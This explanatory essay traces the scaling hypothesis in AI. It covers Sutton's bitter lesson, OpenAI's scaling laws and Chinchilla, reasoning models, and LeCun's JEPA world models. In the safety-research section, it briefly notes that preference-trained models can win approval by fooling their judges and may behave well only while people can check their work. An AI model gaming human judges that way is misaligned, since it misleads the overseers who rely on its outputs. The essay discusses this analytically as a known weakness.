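In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced a company, Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton saying that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs "fundamentally new ideas". One problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Sutton and Javed want to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. They would also keep adding new units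 with random weights, because a network gradually loses its initial variety during ordinary training. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models*, they want to do this without storing or replaying data, which means giving up the technique DeepMind used for Atari.

The company's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, the amount of power Brooks had said the brain uses. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. His projection assumes the steady progress in chips that Brooks doubted. Sutton also had a reason to make the target sound reachable, because Sequoia is a venture capital firm and he mentioned that he had been talking to his hosts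 about investing.

Javed's position is less radical than the company's publicity. He said developers could pretrain their models as much as they liked, and that his main disagreement with them was that the models stop learning afterwards.

### How far four successes support a rule

Sutton's examples are more mixed than his summary of them. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, but evaluated them using thousands of features that its designers had chosen and tuned with a grandmaster's help. Harpy, the most successful program in DARPA's 1970s speech competition, searched efficiently through a network, but its makers had built knowledge of grammar and pronunciation into that network. Go is the clearest case. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but in 2017 a successor that started with only the rules beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

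Sutton also chose the cases after the winners were known. A fair test would include general methods that used a lot of computation and failed, such as the parallel logical deduction of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Sutton could reply that this method did not scale, but if only success shows that a method scales, nobody can use the rule to choose a method in advance. Sutton told Patel he had not expected neural networks to be so good at language, probably their most important success since he wrote the essay.

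The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* cites some broader evidence. An analysis of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference found that they strongly adhered to the lesson's principles. This mainly shows what researchers came to believe, since people can adhere to a mistaken principle. The entry also cites a comparison of reinforcement learning programs, in which general methods for stabilising training did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. This supports the lesson more directly, but only in one area.

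The rule seems most reliable where success is easy to score and practice or data is easy to get, as in all four of Sutton's cases. It is harder to apply to running a company or raising a child. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the rule stops being reliable and what researchers should do then. Sutton might not object to the question, since he told Patel that the lesson describes one 70-year period and need not hold for the next.

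### Which critics to trust

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, two weeks after Sutton published his essay. Their story encouraged people to take researchers with unpopular views more seriously. Sutton applied that lesson to himself when he told Patel he was content to be out of step with his field, perhaps for decades, because he had occasionally "been proved right in the past".

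This is a reasonable way for a scientist to keep going, but outsiders cannot use it to decide whom to believe. Douglas Lenat was just as persistent with Cyc, and most people who spend decades on an unpopular method that fails do not become famous for it. The majority that doubted deep networks in 2000 had identified real problems but wrongly assumed they would last. Faster chips, more data and a different kind of unit removed most of them. A critic's list of what current systems cannot do is therefore more useful if the critic also explains why more computation or a modest change would not help. Sutton at least gives a reason by pointing to the fixed weights.

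The vindicated researchers now disagree with one another too. Hinton thinks LLMs understand what they say and has warned that their successors may surpass people, while LeCun and Sutton think LLMs are a dead end.

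## OpenAI's bet on scale, 2017 to 2026

Ilya Sutskever drew a bolder conclusion from the 2012 ImageNet contest than most researchers did. In a conference talk in December 2014, he said that anyone who trained a very big neural network on a large data set was guaranteed success. A year later he helped Altman, Brockman, Musk and others found OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. By November 2025, according to Fortune, the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to computing power while reportedly earning about $13 billion a year.

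### What they believed before they had results

In the 2014 talk, Sutskever based his confidence on how slow brain cells are. Anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, such as recognising a face, can take only about ten steps in a row. A network with ten layers can also carry out ten steps, so some large network of that depth can probably do the same job. The remaining task is to find the right weights, which takes data and computation. One step in a brain may do far more than one layer of a network, so the argument is not a proof. It also does not cover problems that take a person a week of thought.

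The general idea was older than OpenAI. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about the language model GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen traces it to a few pioneers of neural networks. On this view, intelligence is "just" simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. Branwen also recalls that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had projected decades earlier that computing would not be cheap enough for even insect-level prototypes until the 2010s. Believers could therefore attribute neural networks' long record of disappointing results to the cost of computing. This also protected the idea from refutation, since nobody could yet afford to test it.

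Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020, says that in 2017 he wrote an internal note called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", arguing that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. These included raw computation, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that stays useful as everything else grows. He considers this essentially the same claim as Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", published in 2019. His date and wording deserve some caution because he described the note in interviews years later, when its argument already looked right.

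An email from January 2018 is better evidence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk that computing power would be necessary "(and possibly even sufficient)" to reach AGI. He thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that rivals could copy any published improvement almost immediately. He also doubted that OpenAI could raise enough money to compete with Google. OpenAI released the email (reposted by AI Singapore) during its legal dispute with Musk, and the company had an interest in showing that Musk knew it needed money. Still, Karpathy was writing privately, two years before anyone at OpenAI published a scaling law for language models.

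### From many projects to one

OpenAI's early research included work on robots, video games and software for testing reinforcement learning. One team trained agents to play Dota 2, a strategy game for teams of five. The agents played the equivalent of about 180 years of games a day against copies of themselves, and in April 2019 they beat the reigning world champions. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, credits the result to existing algorithms that OpenAI ran on a massive scale.

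The work that led to the GPT models began in 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. This supported Sutskever's view that a network has to learn about whatever produced a text in order to predict it well. Radford's team then adopted the transformer. GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. All three used nearly the same design, so OpenAI was mostly testing the effect of size.

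Training networks like these cost more than a non-profit could easily raise, and Musk, OpenAI's biggest backer, left the board in February 2018. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, the rising cost of training led OpenAI to create a "capped-profit" company in 2019, controlled by the non-profit. Early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

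Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, treats AGI as the guiding idea of OpenAI's business. This fits Altman's remarks in 2019 that he had no idea how the company would earn revenue, and that he had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to produce a return. Microsoft had a reason to invest whether or not it shared OpenAI's belief in AGI, because it also gained a large customer for its cloud computing.

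The journalist Karen Hao, who visited OpenAI for three days, reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020) that employees voted every year, mostly for fun, on when AGI would arrive. Half of them bet that it would arrive within 15 years. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, published AI researchers had given it even odds of arriving within 45 years. The two groups may have had different kinds of machine in mind, but OpenAI still seems to have gathered people who expected AGI unusually soon.

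Hao wrote that some researchers thought the techniques needed for AGI already existed and only had to be scaled up and assembled, while others wanted an entirely new approach. Most fell in between, but OpenAI stayed close to the first position. She also learned of a secret project there to train a single system on text, images and other data using enormous computing power. OpenAI's leaders considered it the most promising way to AGI and expected other teams to join it eventually.

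OpenAI gave Hao little access after that. According to The Nation (2025), she relied on interviews, company memos and internal messages for her book *Empire of AI*. The memos and messages from the time are harder to dismiss than the accounts of former employees, who may have grievances. Hao told Brodsky, in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, that Sutskever was a "deep learning absolutist" who expected a large enough network to develop humanlike intelligence. In her account, Altman saw scaling as the fastest way to dominate the industry, and Brockman did the engineering to make it work. If she is right, the three men could have agreed to buy computers for different reasons, and OpenAI's spending is weaker evidence of a shared theory of intelligence than it looks.

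OpenAI disbanded its robotics team, which had trained a robot hand called Dactyl in simulations that grew steadily harder and more varied, so that the hand could cope with the real world. In 2019 the hand could solve a Rubik's Cube 60% of the time, according to *Products and applications of OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, revealed in July 2021 that it had been disbanded. He said a lack of data had held robotics back, while the company's methods made huge progress wherever data was plentiful. A spokesperson said OpenAI had made the decision in October 2020, five months after GPT-3 appeared.

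Zaremba's reason follows closely from the belief in scale. If progress comes from more data and computation, a field with little data is a poor place to spend money. But OpenAI may only have thought that it could reach AGI faster by working on text, so the decision does not show that it thought AGI could do without physical skill.

### The scaling law of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues expressed the belief mathematically. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and Amodei guided the project. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

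Their measure is called loss. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% produces a loss of 0.69 and 10% produces 2.30, so lower is better. The model's overall loss is the average over the test text.

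If a model has enough data and training time, its loss L depends on its number of parameters N:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

For 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the right token. For 15 billion, the loss is 1.93 and the probability is about 14%. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), a reduction of about 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

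The results followed this curve across six orders of magnitude, so OpenAI could estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered: a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. This fits Amodei's view that clever design matters little, but the finding applies only to variations on the transformer. When Kaplan and colleagues tried an older kind of network, it predicted words late in a passage less accurately than the transformer did.

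Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a developer with ten times the computation train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. GPT-3 came out four months after their paper and was more than 100 times the size of the largest model in their study. The law may well have encouraged OpenAI to build a model that large, but the bet on scale predates it, because Microsoft had invested six months before the paper appeared.

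The law predicts a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, but not abilities such as arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown whether lower loss would lead to better results on useful tasks. They also suspected that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. GPT-3 later provided an example. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition right only about half the time, while the full version almost always did. The formula predicts that loss falls by about 18% between the two sizes, but nobody could have worked out from that figure that the larger model would add reliably.

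The formula also doesn't specify a level of loss at which a model becomes generally intelligent, so someone could accept every measurement in the paper and still think that no model on the curve will ever be AGI. The curve must also level off eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and the loss cannot fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that their equations contradicted one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They guessed that transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

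In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao calls the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea" rather than a scientific one. That is too sweeping for the scaling law, which other laboratories could test and correct, but much fairer for the claim that lowering a model's loss will lead to general intelligence.

### How Chinchilla changed the balance

DeepMind corrected this two years later. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in the same proportion. A developer who doubles the parameters should also double the training tokens.

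They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model can train on more text with the same computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a large range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the new rule at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher.

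Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula that shows why the balance matters:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the DeepMind team had fitted this formula badly, and refitted it to the published results. With their values (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366), Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08, so the total is lower. The new fit also supported the original advice to increase size and data about equally.

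Kaplan and colleagues had written that "big models may be more important than big data", and several laboratories built very large models on that basis. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the error came partly from how the OpenAI team had set the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the weights. The team had not adjusted the rate to the length of each run, which made longer training look less useful than it was.

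The correction did not weaken the general belief in scale, since it still gave developers a reason to buy more computers. But it made the supply of text a more serious problem. Under the new rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the text and about a hundred times the computation.

### Slower gains and a second thing to scale

In November 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining had levelled off, while Altman wrote on social media that "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February.

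The reports relied largely on unnamed insiders, but they were plausible, and they did not contradict the scaling law. By Kaplan and colleagues' figures, ten times the computation reduces loss by only about 11%, which customers may hardly notice. Loss could therefore have kept falling as the law predicted while the product disappointed people. A shortage of good new text could also have slowed progress. The reports do count against the looser belief that every large increase in pretraining will bring a jump in ability as impressive as the last.

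OpenAI had already found that it could also scale reinforcement learning. In September 2024 it released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and 20 reach the right answer. Training makes the steps in those 20 attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. Over many problems, the model learns useful habits, such as checking its work or abandoning an approach that is failing.

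o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM from the same company, solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computation used in training, and it also rose when the model had more time to think before answering. Each further gain again took more computation than the last, but developers had a new way to improve their models and had barely begun to use it.

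Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thought that pretraining had reached diminishing returns and that reasoning would define 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he nevertheless argued that the three main requirements for AGI already existed: transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning.

OpenAI kept working on pretraining too. In 2026 Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the stages of training multiply one another's effects, because a model that has learned more in pretraining makes fewer mistakes during reinforcement learning and so improves faster. He said a new pretrained model, code-named Spud, came from about two years of research. He also said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go, and that these models would lead to AGI.

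At about this time, the company also dropped its video generator, Sora. Brockman called it "a different branch of the tech tree" and said OpenAI did not have enough computing power to pursue both Sora and its GPT models. The company kept image generation, which runs on the same design as the GPT models. According to The Decoder, research on world models (learned models that predict how an environment changes) continues on a smaller scale for robotics. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that a company has to choose. He also had commercial reasons, since he wanted to save computing power for a personal assistant and for software that does office work.

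### Whether reasoning models confirm the hypothesis

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can reasonably claim that reasoning models confirm it. These models are still transformers that begin with pretraining, and reinforcement learning was decades old when OpenAI applied it to them. The models also improve with more computation. Amodei says that his note included reinforcement learning among the objectives that could scale. If so, the hypothesis had allowed for OpenAI's change in training method from the start.

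Measurements of ability give this answer some support. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a length of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. The length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019 overall. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the general picture is the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The reports of late 2024 therefore did not mean that AI progress as a whole was stalling.

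The opposite answer is that scale was not enough. From 2018 to 2023 OpenAI mostly trained larger models on more text, and when the gains slowed it needed a new training objective. Many of the new gains also depend on someone being able to check the answer. Brockman told Kantrowitz that developers have become very good at training models on tasks they can measure, and that a poem is much harder to grade than code. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so they may make the new method look more general than it is. Astra's results are uneven in the same way, since it does far better in mathematics than on business workflows.

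The hypothesis also risks becoming impossible to refute, because supporters can call any successful addition a modest change, whether it is reinforcement learning, tool use or better memory. Demis Hassabis has said that AGI may need "one or two big innovations" beyond scale, a remark quoted in John D. Cook's blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026). If researchers make those innovations and AGI follows, both sides could claim to have been right.

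The narrow belief that pretraining on more text is enough now looks wrong, or at least like an inefficient way to decide spending. The broader belief that known methods will keep improving with more computation has held up well since 2020, and better than most critics expected, but it is still unclear whether this will lead to AGI. An ability that improved little with more computation of any kind, such as learning lasting lessons from a single day's work, would seriously test the broader belief.

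### Safety research on the same bet

The belief in scale also changed how researchers try to make AI safe. In the blog post *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano, who soon joined OpenAI, considered the possibility that people would build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called such a system "prosaic AGI". It might consist of large neural networks, some simple additions such as memory, and a form of reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers should work out how to align such systems, which means getting them to try to do what their operators want.

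Even someone who gives scaling only a modest chance of producing AGI can accept Christiano's arguments for safety research on existing methods. If those methods are enough, AGI could arrive fairly soon, leaving little time to start safety research from nothing. Researchers can also run experiments on existing methods, whereas they can only speculate about unknown ones. And if nobody can find a way to align prosaic AGI, governments would have a strong reason to coordinate against building it. The objection is that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to much stronger ones, which might behave well only while people can still check their work.

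In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to move in ways the network predicted people would prefer. The training needed about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

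OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The result showed that, for the people using a model, the right training objective could matter more than a hundredfold increase in size. Training on human preferences then became part of ChatGPT, so a safety project helped make language models sell. A known weakness of the method is that it rewards answers that look good to the people judging them, who can be fooled.

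Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, according to an organizational update from the company. He founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the work on the scaling law. They gave up a lot by leaving, which suggests that they believed what they had written.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said it expected rapid progress, partly because of the scaling laws, and admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. It concluded that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety techniques work only on large models. One such technique has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, which small models do too badly to be worth studying. Anthropic also wanted to test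 whether safety techniques keep working as models get larger.

These reasons support studying large models more strongly than they support building and selling them. A new frontier lab adds competition, which can push every company to move faster. Anthropic acknowledged this danger and said it had first trained its model Claude in early 2022, held it back to avoid speeding up the race, and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The argument for building and selling models also suited Anthropic because it needed revenue to pay for computers. Outside researchers could do some of the same work, but only if labs gave them enough access to their models.

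If AGI turns out to need a very different design, some of this safety research will lose its value. Methods for reading a model's written reasoning, for example, would not help with a system that plans without words. Learning from human preferences would probably transfer more easily, since Christiano and his colleagues first used it on a simulated robot.

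## Yann LeCun, Meta and the researchers who left to try other routes

Yann LeCun thinks AGI will need a very different design from the one OpenAI has scaled up. He spent twelve years at Meta, where he founded the research laboratory FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) and later became chief AI scientist. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work around LLMs, and LeCun left to start a company that would build an alternative. Other well-known researchers have also left large labs because they think LLMs lack something, but they disagree about what.

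### Why LeCun thinks predicting text is not enough

LeCun set out his case in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He started from how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems fell short of human reliability even after millions of practice runs in simulation. LeCun attributes the difference to the world model the teenager already has. Infants learn in their first months, mostly by watching, that objects continue to exist when hidden and fall when unsupported. Someone who knows how objects move can predict that taking a bend too fast is dangerous without first skidding off the road.

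LeCun argued that much of this knowledge does not appear in any text. Douglas Lenat had noticed the same gap and paid people to type the missing knowledge into Cyc, whereas LeCun wants machines to learn it from video.

LeCun gave two reasons why larger LLMs would not solve the problem. The first was that their way of handling uncertainty would not work for video. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but a video has far too many possible next frames. Even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 dots has 2^256 possible versions, or about 10^77, so no system could list them all. The second was that LLMs could not plan by searching for a course of action that would achieve a goal. He also wrote that giving them a new goal as they ran was "essentially impossible".

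His claim about goals had become much less convincing by 2026, when people routinely gave LLMs a goal in plain words and let them work on it for hours. LeCun still means something more specific by planning. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he explained that a system should predict what the world will be like after an action and use that prediction to choose what to do. His argument about uncertainty is stronger. A video generator avoids listing every possible future by producing one plausible continuation, but it still has to produce every pixel, which takes a lot of computation.

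In LeCun's proposed design, one module suggests sequences of actions, a world model predicts where each would lead, and another module scores the results. The system carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks at the world again and repeats the process. LeCun admitted large gaps in the proposal. Complex tasks also need a module that breaks them into smaller goals, which he called the "most mysterious" part of the design because he could not say how it would work.

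### How JEPA learns

LeCun's idea for the world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The version for video learns in five steps:

1. The training program divides a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, called encodings.
3. A second copy of the encoder does the same for the complete clip.
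4. Another network, the predictor, uses the encodings of the visible patches to predict the encodings of the hidden ones.
5. The program adds up the differences between the predicted and actual numbers, and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the total.

For example, if the predictor gives 0.2 and 0.9 for two numbers that are really 0.1 and 0.5, the error is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

Suppose the clip shows a car passing a tree. A program that predicts pixels makes an error for every leaf it puts in the wrong place. JEPA predicts only the encoding, which can omit the leaves. Nobody can predict exactly how the leaves will move, so including them would add to the error. Training therefore favours encodings that keep the car's path and drop the leaves. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

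The encoder could discard everything and produce the same numbers for every clip. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the training program sets the second encoder's weights to a slowly changing average of the first encoder's weights, rather than adjusting them directly. In practice, this keeps the encodings informative.

Unpredictable things can also be important. A driver cannot predict whether a child will run into the road, but has to allow for it. LeCun's 2022 design included extra variables to represent several possible futures, but V-JEPA 2, the version Meta tested on robots, makes a single prediction.

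### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor to take account of a robot arm's movements, using less than 62 hours of robot video and the arm's position in each frame. The videos had no labels showing what task the arm was meant to do or whether it succeeded.

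A researcher gives the robot a task by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The system samples 800 possible movements, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and compares these predictions with the encoding of the photograph. It samples again around the best movements, for ten rounds in all. The arm then makes the chosen movement, and the system repeats the process from a new camera image.

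Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that had not supplied any of the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate people controlling robots, and, in only one of the laboratories, with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted to plan in the same way.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos (one laboratory) |
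| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the arm to a point | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | no result given |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | no result given |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 0% |

The comparison with Cosmos supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. Picking up and placing an object took up to 18 movements, or about five minutes of planning for V-JEPA 2 and more than an hour for Cosmos. But with only 20 trials, a success rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which may be why the robot seems better at picking up and placing a cup than at simply grasping it.

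The experiment provides less evidence about planning. For the longer tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, so people had already broken the task into parts. Assran and colleagues write that the further ahead the system plans, the less accurate its predictions become, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. This growth is the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described in 1973. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

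V-JEPA 2 also benefited from scaling. More data, more parameters, longer training and higher resolution together raised its average score on six recognition tests by four points, to 88.2%. The researchers connected it to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos. LeCun's design could therefore become part of a system that also uses an LLM, even if he is right that an LLM alone is not enough.

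Nobody has tried the design at the scale of the largest LLMs, so it is hard to know how capable it could become. The paper's figures imply that a single chip would have needed about seven years to train the largest encoder. The 100,000 chips OpenAI used for Astra could train it in less than 40 minutes if they were no slower and divided the work perfectly.

### How Meta reorganised

Meta published V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. That month it also hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data company Scale AI, as its chief AI officer, and invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI as part of the deal. According to Fortune (2025), Meta had fallen behind. Its latest LLM family, Llama 4, had disappointed people, and critics said Meta had published misleading benchmark results for it. Meta also had no reasoning model to compete with o1 and its successors.

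On 30 June Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight". He put FAIR, the Llama teams and a new laboratory for future models into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang. The memo named 11 researchers hired from outside. Seven had worked on OpenAI's models, and another had led DeepMind's work on Gopher and Chinchilla. Zuckerberg did not mention world models. In July, Fortune reported that Shengjia Zhao, one of the recruits from OpenAI, would be the organisation's chief scientist.

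FAIR survived another reorganisation in August as one of four divisions, but Joelle Pineau, who ran it, had left in April, according to Climateer Invest (2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some of FAIR's senior directors were among the 600 people whose jobs Meta cut at Superintelligence Labs. On 19 November LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year. He said Meta would partner with his new company.

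Meta's LLMs were worse than its rivals', which gave the company a simpler reason to concentrate on LLMs than the conversion to the scaling hypothesis that Zuckerberg's memo suggests. LeCun later told the Financial Times, in an interview summarised by The Decoder, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) argues that every large technology company now needs good LLMs, whether or not they lead to superintelligence, and calls Meta's use of that word marketing. If Semafor is right, Meta's decision could make business sense even if LeCun is correct about AGI.

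LeCun does not claim that Meta ordered him to stop his research, though he called Wang "inexperienced" in the same interview and may have a grievance. VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* reports that Wang was briefly his direct superior but, by LeCun's account, did not direct his work. The cuts still mattered because LeCun needed experienced colleagues as well as permission. He also told the interviewer that many people at Meta would rather he did not call LLMs a dead end in public.

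### What AMI Labs has raised and produced

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is based in Paris. In March 2026, when it was less than three months old, it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. The sum is enormous for the first round of a company with no product, but Meta had planned to spend about as much on AI data centres every five or six days in 2025, or $64 billion to $72 billion over the year.

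Investors could back LeCun without being sure he is right. Nvidia sells chips to people who build LLMs or world models, so it gains from keeping both groups in business. For the other investors, even a small chance that he is right might justify the investment.

The company says its models will predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, an Arabic summary of a TechCrunch report from September 2026, says that co-founder Michael Rabbat described the company as still researching and building. Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, gave no product plans or dates.

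Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle, released in late May, offered a proof concerning JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle. A September paper, *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), uses V-JEPA's encodings to build "world-action models". This research has made some progress, but it is a long way from producing a robot that can plan an unfamiliar job by itself.

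Astra's release did not change LeCun's mind. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that on 16 September he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He also used this view to dismiss Dario Amodei's warning that companies could lose control of frontier models. His argument does not quite follow, because a system could do serious harm without matching human intelligence.

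Other companies use the term "world model" for something different. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, builds models that generate three-dimensional environments for uses such as games and robot training. KultureGeek's *AMD rachète World Labs pour 8,2 milliards de dollars et contrer Nvidia* reports that the chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy the company, which has about 70 employees, for $8.2 billion in shares. The price shows that world models are valuable, but it is weak evidence for JEPA, because World Labs generates the kind of visual detail that LeCun wants to leave out.

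### Sutskever and the "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever once said that a very big network with enough data was guaranteed to succeed. In 2024 he left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

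Sutskever thinks models generalise much worse than people, meaning that what they learn from one problem helps them less with another. He compared LLMs to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and Sutskever expects that student to have the better career. He suspects developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why a model can score well on tests and still make basic mistakes in practical work.

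Sutskever said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. He later added that scaling would keep improving models, but that something important would still be missing. Astra's uneven results fit his view, but they also fit the view that developers only need to train models on more kinds of work.

Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion and turned down an offer from Meta. It has published almost nothing about its methods, which would keep larger competitors from copying a good idea but also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the company has one.

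### Silver and learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, thinks AI depends too much on human data, which can't teach a system what people have yet to discover. AlphaGo's successor, which learned without human games, is evidence for his view, at least in Go.

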